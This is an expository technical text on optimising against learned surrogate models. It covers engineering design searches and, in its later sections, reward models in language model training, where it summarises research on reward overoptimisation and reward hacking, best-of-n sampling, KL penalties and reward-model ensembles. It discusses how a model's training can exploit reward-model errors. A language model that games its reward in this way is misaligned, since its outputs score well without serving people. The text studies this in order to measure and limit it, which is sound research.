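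Harada and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. After each generation, their genetic algorithm pools 100 parents with 100 children and keeps the best 100. Good plans spread quickly, and the population becomes a set of near-copies. Crossover between near-copies produces more near-copies, and mutation changes only about one of the 190 durations in each child. The ten plans sent to the simulator are then almost identical to plans it has already tested, so retraining on them gives the network little information about the rest of the design space. The particles in a swarm, by contrast, keep their own velocities and personal bests, so they continue to visit different plans, and each round of simulator tests provides new information.

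The network's errors fit this explanation. In the swarm retrained from 100 plans, the average error on newly proposed plans fell as the search went on, while in the corresponding genetic algorithm it was low but did not improve. In the genetic algorithm retrained from 8,200 plans, the error was about 1 per cent, but Harada and colleagues found that the algorithm had converged before the network took over and was proposing nearly identical plans. A search can therefore show a low error because it keeps proposing similar plans, even if the surrogate has not become accurate over a wider area.

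The evidence is weaker for the version that started from 100 plans. They inferred the loss of diversity from the stalled search and the flat error, and did not test whether diversity would recover with more mutation or gentler selection. The rapid convergence also depends on the particular settings used. A genetic algorithm that replaced more of its parents, or kept a minimum distance between designs, might have benefited from retraining as much as the swarm did.

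In *Machine Learning—Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) used a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, with equal access to true tests, to search for the settings at which simulations of economic behaviour reproduce given data. In every round, a surrogate ranked the candidates, the simulator tested the half ranked best, and the program retrained the surrogate. Habtemariam and Lee tried 48 combinations of optimiser, surrogate and measure of fit, some of them without a surrogate, on two economic models.

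On one economic model, the best combination with a surrogate recovered the correct settings with 20 per cent less error than the best one without. On the other model, the error was 64 per cent lower, and a different combination was best. But choosing the best of many combinations inflates the apparent gain, just as choosing the best of many designs does. Of the 48 combinations, 40 used a surrogate and eight did not. If all were equally good and their measured errors varied independently with a standard deviation of s, the best of the 40 would still appear better than the best of the eight by about 0.7s.

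Averaged over the measures of fit, no surrogate significantly improved accuracy on either economic model. The only significant changes were losses of accuracy when the genetic algorithm used the two simplest surrogates. With half the candidates in each round going to the simulator, the surrogates saved computing time more reliably than they improved accuracy.

Many comparisons run a true test only on the winner. Akhan, Açikgözoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective optimization of ultrasound-assisted extraction for enhanced bioactive recovery from bee bread*, looked for the best way to extract antioxidants from bee bread, a fermented pollen. They fitted Gaussian processes to 15 laboratory extractions that varied in ultrasound strength, time and ethanol concentration. The only constraints were the bounds on these three variables. They compared Bayesian selection with random sampling,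 a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm and a method modelled on how whales hunt. The Bayesian method chose its candidates in a single cycle, without refitting to new extractions, so it had no advantage from extra true tests.

They then ran an extraction under conditions chosen from the Bayesian candidates. It yielded 17.3 milligrams of phenolic compounds per gram, compared with 16.6 for the best of the original 15 extractions, and had higher antioxidant activity than any of them. This is good evidence for the chosen conditions, but it doesn't show that Bayesian selection was better than the other four methods, because the final experiment didn't test conditions chosen by those methods. Its other extractions were controls without ultrasound. With three variables and a well-spread sample, the other methods might have led to equally good conditions.

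### Counting false-feasible designs

None of these experiments reports how often each optimiser returned a false-feasible design. In the power-module, traffic and bee-bread studies, the searches had no limit on a predicted outcome, so a design could perform worse than predicted but could not be infeasible. *ShapeBench* penalises broken constraints in some tasks, but it mainly compares objective values and errors in predicted drag and lift. The distillation study by Ravutla and colleagues, described earlier, simulated the designs that different solvers found on the same networks and checked their purity, but it tested only one design per search, and one infeasible result among ten is too few to compare the solvers.

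Such a count needs many true tests. If one optimiser returned false-feasible designs 30 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, an experimenter would need about 93 independent results from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Repeated runs on one fixed surrogate aren't independent tests of how often an optimiser returns false-feasible designs. If an optimiser finds the same false-feasible design in all 30 runs, the experimenter has learned that the optimiser is consistent and that this surrogate has one serious error. Another surrogate, fitted to different simulations, might have its worst error elsewhere or have none that matters. To measure the rate across surrogates, the experimenter has to fit a new surrogate to a new sample for each repeat and run every optimiser on it. Comparing the returned designs at similar predicted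 scores, as well as at equal budgets, would help to show whether an optimiser returns fewer false-feasible designs because it is safer or because it searches less effectively.

The power-module simulation takes 2.9 hours per design, so training 93 surrogates on 48 designs each would require almost 13,000 hours of simulation before any search began. XFOIL takes about half a second per design, so the simulations for the whole experiment would take about 13 hours, even with 1,000 training designs for each surrogate and two optimisers to compare.

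## Keeping the search where the surrogate can be trusted

Infill corrects a surrogate's errors in the regions the search visits, but it requires new true tests. If these are too expensive or impossible, an engineer can restrict the search instead, usually by keeping it close to the tested designs, penalising uncertain predictions, or training the surrogate to give unfamiliar designs pessimistic scores. Tightening any of these restrictions rejects real improvements along with false-feasible designs, because the data don't show which apparent improvements away from the tested designs are real.

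### Infill

In the plate example, the search first returns a 3.83 mm plate, which fails when tested because its true stress is 26.1 MPa, above the 20 MPa limit. Refitting the straight line with this result gives 34.23 − 2.574x, which reaches the limit at about 5.53 mm. The true stress there is 18.1 MPa, so a single failed test has moved the search to a feasible plate. If the engineer keeps testing each returned plate and refitting the line, the next two rounds give 5.33 and 5.22 mm.

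The refitted line errs in the other direction. It predicts 21.4 MPa for the 5 mm plate, so the best plate is now false-infeasible and the search approaches it slowly from the safe side. This is partly because a straight line can't follow the curve of the true stress. If the surrogate were a chain of straight segments joining the test results, the first failed test would have moved the search to 5.23 mm.

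In the power-module study, infill worked best at the balanced designs that the optimisers found. After the first search, Yeh's surrogates underpredicted ceramic stress by 16.5 and 13.4 per cent at the most balanced designs from the two stronger optimisers. After one round of infill, the predictions at the new balanced designs were 1.2 per cent too low and 2.5 per cent too high. Predictions also improved at four designs that Yeh had not added to the training data, where the average stress error fell from 14.0 to 6.7 per cent.

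The error at the lowest-stress designs levelled off at about 10 per cent, even after a second round of infill. Each new search favours designs whose stress the refitted surrogate underestimates, so some underestimation tends to remain, although part of the error may come from the simulation mesh. The study used 23 simulations to check designs, on top of the 60 in the original database, and none of the 23 gave a stress below the database's lowest.

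Infill corrects the surrogate's errors only where the search samples, so a region that the surrogate wrongly rejects may never be tested. The design returned after the last refit still needs a true test.

### Limits around the data

The simplest limit keeps each variable within its range in the training data, but the search can still reach combinations with no training data nearby. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) used a trained neural network to search for the engine design and driving style that would emit the least nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide on a 25-minute drive. The network predicted emissions and torque from the fuel injection, engine speed and compression ratio, and the engine had to deliver a prescribed torque in each second of the drive. With only the separate ranges as limits, the search moved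 to such combinations and returned an engine with negative predicted emissions.

Yang and colleagues then restricted the search to the convex hull of the training data, which contains every weighted average of the training designs x₁ to x_N:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, with every weight at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1

The hull is stricter than a separate range for each variable when the variables change together. Suppose every tested plate is either thin with a small hole or thick with a large one. Crossover can then produce a thin plate with a large hole, which separate ranges would allow but the hull excludes.

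When the search was limited to the hull, the solutions looked like the training data and the negative emissions disappeared. Yang and colleagues point out that the true minimum may lie far from the data, and that finding it would require alternating between searching and running new true tests. For the three tested plates, the hull runs from 6 to 10 mm, so the search would return the 6 mm plate, which is safe but 20 per cent thicker than necessary.

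A hull can also contain large untested areas. If the tested designs form a ring, the empty middle is inside the hull. A limit on the distance to the nearest tested designs closes off the middle of a large ring, and it also allows short steps beyond the hull. On the plate's original fitted line, with a heavy penalty, it gives these results:

| Greatest distance allowed from a tested plate (mm) | Plate returned (mm) | True stress (MPa) |
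|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.50 | 22.2 |
| 2.5 | 3.83 | 26.1 |

A limit of 1 mm gives the best plate, but the three tests give an engineer no reason to choose 1 mm over 1.5 mm. With several variables, the engineer also has to decide how to combine distances in millimetres, degrees and other units. If one variable affects stress much more than the others, two designs can be close by the chosen measure and still have very different stresses.

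### Charging for uncertainty

Instead of setting a distance, the engineer can add a multiple k of the predicted standard deviation σ(x) to each predicted constraint value before calculating the penalty:

f(x) + r · max(0, ĝ(x) + kσ(x))

Increasing k moves the point where the penalty starts, which increasing the weight r does not do. With normally distributed prediction errors, a design avoids the penalty only if its probability of feasibility is at least Φ(k), which is 84 per cent for k = 1 and 98 per cent for k = 2.

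The table uses a large penalty weight and the simplified Gaussian process from the section on Bayesian optimisation. The standard deviation of this process grows as plate thickness falls below 6 mm.

| k | Plate returned (mm) | True stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.83 | 26.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.55 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.02 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 5.51 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 5.83 | 17.2 |

These results depend on a reasonable standard deviation. If the engineer used 0.7 MPa for every plate, based on the scatter of the three tests around the line, the search with k = 2 would return a 4.67 mm plate with a true stress of 21.4 MPa.

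For neural networks, engineers often estimate the standard deviation from an ensemble. They train several networks, average the predictions, and use the spread between them as the uncertainty. The error of network j at a given design has two parts:

errorⱼ = c + dⱼ

All the networks share the part c, while dⱼ is specific to network j. Averaging many networks shrinks the specific part towards zero but leaves c unchanged. The spread between the networks doesn't include c either, so their predictions can be close together and all be wrong.

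Three straight lines can stand in for the networks, each fitted to a different pair of the three plate tests. At 4.4 mm they predict 20.0, 19.3 and 17.0 MPa, so all three accept the plate. Its true stress is 22.7 MPa, 14 per cent over the limit. All three predictions are too low because the true stress rises more and more steeply below 6 mm, while a straight line has a constant slope. Networks with the same design and the same gaps in their training data can also share an error, and so can the reward models in an ensemble.

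Cadena and Merlo (2026), in *CHORD*, saw a mild case of this in the design of stellarators, fusion machines that confine hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. Averaging four surrogates trained on the same data raised the accuracy of feasibility predictions on held-out designs from 96.8 to 97.6 per cent. For the designs the search selected, however, all four predicted objective values roughly 10 to 20 per cent better than the simulator gave. Averaging reduced the scatter of the errors but did not remove this bias.

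### Calibrated margins for a glider wing

Held-out designs can show how much larger the margin should be than the ensemble's spread. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, combined such margins with a distance limit. They ran 150,000 simulations in Tornado, a program that calculates the air forces on a wing. They trained an ensemble of five networks on 73,000 of the results and set aside another 15,000 to calibrate the margins, as follows:

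1. For each calibration case and each of 14 outputs, divide the prediction error by the ensemble's spread plus a small constant.
2. Keep the largest of the 14 ratios.
3. Find the value that this largest ratio stays within in 95 per cent of the cases. It was 3.34.
4. For a new wing, set each output's margin to 3.34 times the spread plus the constant.

The largest ratio matters because a wing has to meet all its constraints at once. On ordinary held-out cases, the ensemble's uncalibrated 95 per cent intervals contained all 14 true values only 17.5 per cent of the time. Calibrating each output separately raised this to 58.3 per cent, and calibrating the largest ratio raised it to 94.7 per cent. On 12,000 cases chosen to be extreme, the intervals with the same margins contained all 14 values only 73.8 per cent of the time. Using separate margins for cases further from the data raised this to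 91.1 per cent, but those margins were about 55 per cent wider on average.

Fath Lipaei and colleagues rescaled the inputs and measured each case's average distance to its 20 nearest training points. They set the distance limit at the 95th percentile for the calibration cases.

They then generated 16,384 wing shapes and examined each at three speeds. At each speed they chose the angle of attack at which the predicted lift equalled the aircraft's weight. A wing passed only if its lift stayed within 5 per cent of the weight across the whole margin. It also had to meet the distance limit and the constraints on stability and wing-root loads, again with margins. This left 2,998 wings, of which 198 offered the best trade-offs between drag, bending load and directional stability. They picked 20 of these 198 and simulated each at all three speeds.

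All 60 simulations met every constraint. All 14 outputs fell within the calibrated margins in 58 simulations, whereas they all fell within the uncalibrated intervals in only ten. In both simulations that missed the calibrated margins, drag at the lowest speed was just above the margin. One was of the wing with the lowest predicted bending load and the other was of the wing with the best predicted directional stability, so the margins failed at two extremes of the trade-off.

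This result is much better than that of Thind and colleagues, whose margins held for as few as 17 per cent of returned designs. The glider search was probably less likely to exploit the surrogate's errors, because it screened a fixed list of shapes, stayed near a very large training set, and ranked wings by pessimistic values of the three objectives. Calibration supports the 95 per cent figure only for designs drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, so Fath Lipaei and colleagues treat the 58 out of 60 as an observation rather than a guarantee for optimised wings. The 60 simulations also cover only 20 different shapes.

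The margins greatly reduced the choice of wings:

| Rule | Wings accepted |
|---|---|
| Predictions without margins | 9,409 |
| 90 per cent margins | 5,736 |
| 95 per cent margins | 2,998 |
| 95 per cent margins, no distance limit | 3,077 |

The 95 per cent margins removed about two-thirds of the wings that the predictions alone would have accepted, while the distance limit removed only 79 more. With a lift tolerance of 3 per cent instead of 5, only 40 wings would have passed. Fath Lipaei and colleagues simulated none of the rejected wings, so the study doesn't show how many infeasible designs the two rules removed.

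Many of the rejected wings might have been fine. In the 60 simulations, the lift was off by 0.6 per cent on average and by 2.4 per cent at most, less than half of what the constraint allowed. But the ensemble's spread was probably larger for the rejected wings, and their errors may have been larger too.

### Training a pessimistic surrogate

Conservative Objective Models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, build the caution into the surrogate itself. The method is for problems where a higher score is better. During training, a short search follows the surrogate's slope uphill from known designs, and the training then lowers the predictions at the designs it reaches. In simplified form, the training minimises:

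error on tested designs + α × (average prediction at designs the search reaches − average prediction at tested designs)

A larger α pushes the surrogate's predictions lower for the designs the search reaches. Subtracting the average prediction at tested designs removes any advantage from lowering all predictions equally. For a learned constraint, the engineer would reverse the signs so that unfamiliar designs get a higher predicted stress.

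Dao and colleagues included this method in their comparison on the six Design-Bench tasks. The figures are again the average true score of the best of 128 returned designs. The ensemble column shows results for a search that optimises the lowest prediction from several networks.

| Task | Best in the data | Ordinary surrogate | Ensemble | Conservative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.399 | 0.896 |
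| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.937 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 0.483 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA) | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA) | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| ChEMBL (drug molecules) | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.653 | 0.633 |

All three searches followed the surrogate's slope. On the robot tasks, the search ended below the best design in the data with an ordinary surrogate, and clearly above it with conservative training. The ensemble helped much less on the Ant task. On the other four tasks, the ordinary surrogate led to better designs than any in the data, and conservative training made the results slightly worse, by no more than the variation between runs. ICT, a method from 2023, scored 0.930 and 0.938 on the two robots in the same comparison, so it improved little on the 2021 method.

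A conservative surrogate can also steer the search away from unusual designs that are good. On the Ant task, the best design from CMA-ES with an ordinary surrogate scored 1.915, as reported earlier, much better than the designs found with the conservative surrogate. The optimisers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conservative surrogate.

The pessimism applies mainly to designs near those the search reached during training. A genetic algorithm or a swarm may reach other designs, whose predictions are still too good. Dao and colleagues raise this concern about several such methods, which help less if they correct the surrogate in regions the final search rarely visits. None of the six tasks has a learned constraint, so the scores don't show how often a conservative surrogate would accept an infeasible design.

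### A stellarator search that an extra penalty made worse

Cadena and Merlo kept their search near the data by changing which variables it could adjust. A stellarator design in their study is the shape of the plasma's outer surface, which takes 81 numbers to describe. They trained one network, the encoder, to compress known feasible shapes into 16 numbers, and another, the decoder, to turn those numbers back into a shape. During training they also penalised the decoder when a shape it produced between two feasible ones was predicted to break a constraint. A search over the 16 numbers can propose only shapes that the decoder produces, which tend to resemble the training shapes.

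They ran CMA-ES on a frozen surrogate in both forms and simulated 50 designs from each. Lower scores mean the magnetic field is closer to an ideal form that confines particles well. When CMA-ES adjusted the 81 numbers directly, none of the 50 designs was feasible. The designs were about 27.6 units from the nearest training shape, while neighbouring training shapes are about 1.2 units apart. The surrogate predicted a score of −4.73 for them, better than any of the million feasible designs on record, but the simulator failed to reach a solution. When CMA-ES adjusted the 16 numbers, all 50 designs were feasible.

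The two searches had different starting points and step sizes, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Other methods that adjusted the 81 original variables produced up to 88 per cent feasible designs, so searching over those variables doesn't always fail.

A fixed safety margin also worked well in this study. Cadena and Merlo gave the decoder 10,000 random sets of 16 numbers, along with target physical properties for the shapes. When they allowed the targets to reach the constraint limits, only 4 of the 50 designs with the best predicted scores were feasible in the simulator. Keeping the targets inside the limits by 0.005 raised this to 22, and a margin of 0.01 raised it to 50. All the infeasible designs slightly violated the same stability constraint, which the surrogate predicted with errors of about 0.001.

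They then tried to improve the CMA-ES search over the 16 numbers with an additional penalty for inconsistency. The program decoded each set of 16 numbers into a shape, encoded that shape back into 16 numbers, and penalised any difference between the two sets. This was sensible because the difference tended to be larger for shapes further from the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

Both versions of the search used 300,000 surrogate evaluations and could send up to 50 sufficiently different designs to the simulator. With the penalty, the search found only nine such designs, and five of them were feasible. Without it, all 50 were feasible, and the best score was −3.66, compared with −3.35 with the penalty. Cadena and Merlo tested this on a single trained model and did not establish why the penalty did harm. The penalty measures how well the encoder and decoder agree, not whether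 a shape meets the constraints, so it may have drawn the search to shapes that the two networks reproduced well but that were close to a constraint limit.

Staying close to the data also limited what the search could achieve. Cadena and Merlo simulated 50 of the best designs from the training data. All 50 were feasible, and the best scored −3.89, which was better than the −3.66 from the search over the 16 numbers. The scores are logarithms, so the best training design was about 40 per cent closer to the ideal field than the best design from this search.

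## Reward models as surrogates: what overoptimisation experiments measured

Developers who push a language model towards answers that a reward model scores highly are also searching a surrogate. The engineering terms have these counterparts:

| Engineering design | Language model |
|---|---|
| Design | Answer to a prompt |
| True test | Human judgement |
| Surrogate | Reward model |
| Training support | The starting model's usual answers |
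| Surrogate gap | Gap between the learned reward and the human judgement, which widens in overoptimisation |
| Infill | New human judgements of the trained model's answers |

The starting model's answers play the part of training support because developers usually collect human judgements on pairs of answers that this model wrote.

Training a language model resembles engineering design less closely in some respects. An engineer wants one good design and can test it before building it, whereas a language model answers many prompts, and nobody judges most of the answers before users read them. Training therefore produces a probability distribution over answers, and experiments report average scores.

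A reward model also learns from comparisons, so only differences between its scores mean anything. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Adding 5 points to both scores does not change that chance, so there is no fixed pass mark like the plate's stress limit. Learned safety costs are closer to a learned constraint, but the experiments in this section used a single reward.

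### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Choosing the top scorer from a list in this way leads to the optimizer's curse, so the chosen answer's score tends to be too high.

KL divergence measures how far the procedure has moved the distribution of answers. It is the average, over the answers that the new procedure returns, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one has become. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, an answer at position u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before, so:

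KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It is an upper limit when answers can repeat, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, the divergence is zero for any n.

A milder version, soft best-of-n, chooses among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). If three answers score 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, it returns the highest-scoring answer 67 per cent of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that soft best-of-n reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

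Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of such steps, answers that the starting model would almost never have written can become common. Developers usually subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

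maximise (average learned reward) − β × KL

The charge depends on how far the model has moved, not on whether the reward model is right about the new answers.

### The gold-reward experiment

Collecting enough human judgements to follow an answer's true quality throughout training is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. Their experiment had four steps:

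1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. The reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.
4. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold reward model as well.

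The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward measured from the starting model's average, the curves that fitted best were:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models, and this β is not the penalty weight. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers, so in this example nobody would get that far by best-of-n. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently, because ln d grows more slowly than d. That curve can't be right very close to the starting model,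 where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they already had.

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward would be a fixed fraction of the learned reward, as in Smith and Winkler's correction. Answers would score lower than the reward model predicted, but more optimisation would never make them worse. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must grow as the answers move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, which still gives higher scores to longer answers after the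 extra length stops helping. They attribute the β term mostly to errors of this kind.

One prompt in the experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small reward model scored ten answers, the highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. But among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer had a gold reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

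Larger reward models reached higher peaks. The β for each method fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, while the α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

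The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between learned and gold reward was nearly the same. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence that stronger language models don't exploit a reward model more.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their results were much more similar at equal learned reward, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between learned and true reward and reached a higher peak in true reward.

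The gold reward is only a model of human judgement, trained on people's choices, and people sometimes prefer an answer that just looks right. The experiment leaves out that source of error. The small reward models also had the same kind of architecture as the gold one, so they may share errors with it that a comparison with people would expose.

### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the learned reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A heavier penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at that divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

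Stopping early can still prevent a lot of harm. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. As the divergence grew, the reward model's accuracy on the language model's current answers dropped towards 50 per cent, which is chance level. With a weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed.

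A given divergence isn't equally safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards variety in the answers instead of closeness to the starting model. Divergence grew steadily in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, while a model with 2.8 billion overoptimised severely at similar divergences.

The protection also depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose the starting model writes a useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A trained model that writes it 1 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08, but its average learned reward is 100 points higher. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a one-in-a-million error would be about 4.8 points, and the same change would add only 0.05. Kwa,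 Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). With light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, loosening the penalty can lead to ever better answers. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails.

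### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that:

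gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how much comparisons on some prompts help with others.

The formula combines two limits. Even with perfect knowledge of the gold reward, moving the distribution by K can't raise the average by more than σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't identify an answer better than the best of those. The second limit grows slowly with M. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

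Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise the limit on the gain and only creates more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. The useful amount of divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or up to ten times as many answers in best-of-n. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable grows with ln(p√(2M)), which would justify about half that increase in divergence. Since nobody knows p for a real reward model, developers can use the theory to adjust a divergence limit when the data grow, but not to choose the initial limit.

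Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each trained model, they recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n. With the smallest model size and error-free preference labels, a curve in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

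A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. The two curves can't be distinguished for the smallest reward model, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels. The experiment clearly shows strongly diminishing returns from more data.

These fits concern the height of the peak, so the advice on how much divergence to allow before stopping rests mainly on the theory. The theory also assumes that the surrogate makes the best possible use of the data, so the predicted gain levels off where Gao and colleagues saw a fall. Aouad and colleagues got similar results with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweighted the same 8,192 answers. Neither method could reach answers outside that sample, so the formula remains untested for a language model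 whose training takes it well beyond its usual answers.

### Ensembles of reward models

Engineers often average several surrogates or penalise disagreement between them, and researchers have tried both with reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

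- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −0.4, and all score another answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1.2, but the second has the higher minimum. The second also ranks higher under the third rule with a multiple of 0.5, which lowers the first answer's score to 1.04 and leaves the second's at 1.2.

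Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did. All three improved the final gold reward by up to about 75 per cent over the average single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

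Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models separately (the long first stage of training, on general text), then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But on two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to score each other's top answers too highly.

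Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat single models. Some faults persisted with every ensemble. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced ones that were too long, and training for helpfulness led to overuse of stock answer formats. All the reward models rewarded these faults, so averaging their scores could not remove them.

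Two papers from 2026 put this in mathematical form. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased reward models, the shortfall in gold reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. If they share a bias, some of the shortfall remains however many there are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models or AI judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

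variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.6σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5σ². In one test, averaging four judges reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. That figure may be too pessimistic, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like an error shared by all four.

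Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, the same weakness that ensembles of engineering surrogates have.

Their practical test used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of the 120 test problems. At least one answer was correct for 36.7 per cent of the problems, which was therefore the highest score any selection method could reach. Choosing by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, and using the best single judge, chosen in advance, gave one for 7.5 per cent. The more elaborate rules scored between 9.2 and 10.8 per cent, and none differed reliably from the mean. Averaging reduced the overrating of the chosen answers more clearly than it improved the choices.

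Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single reward model in reinforcement learning. The ensemble had three smaller reward models, so that its total size was about the same, and it penalised disagreement. The figures are the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a human-written one:

| Task and language model | Starting model | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
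| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

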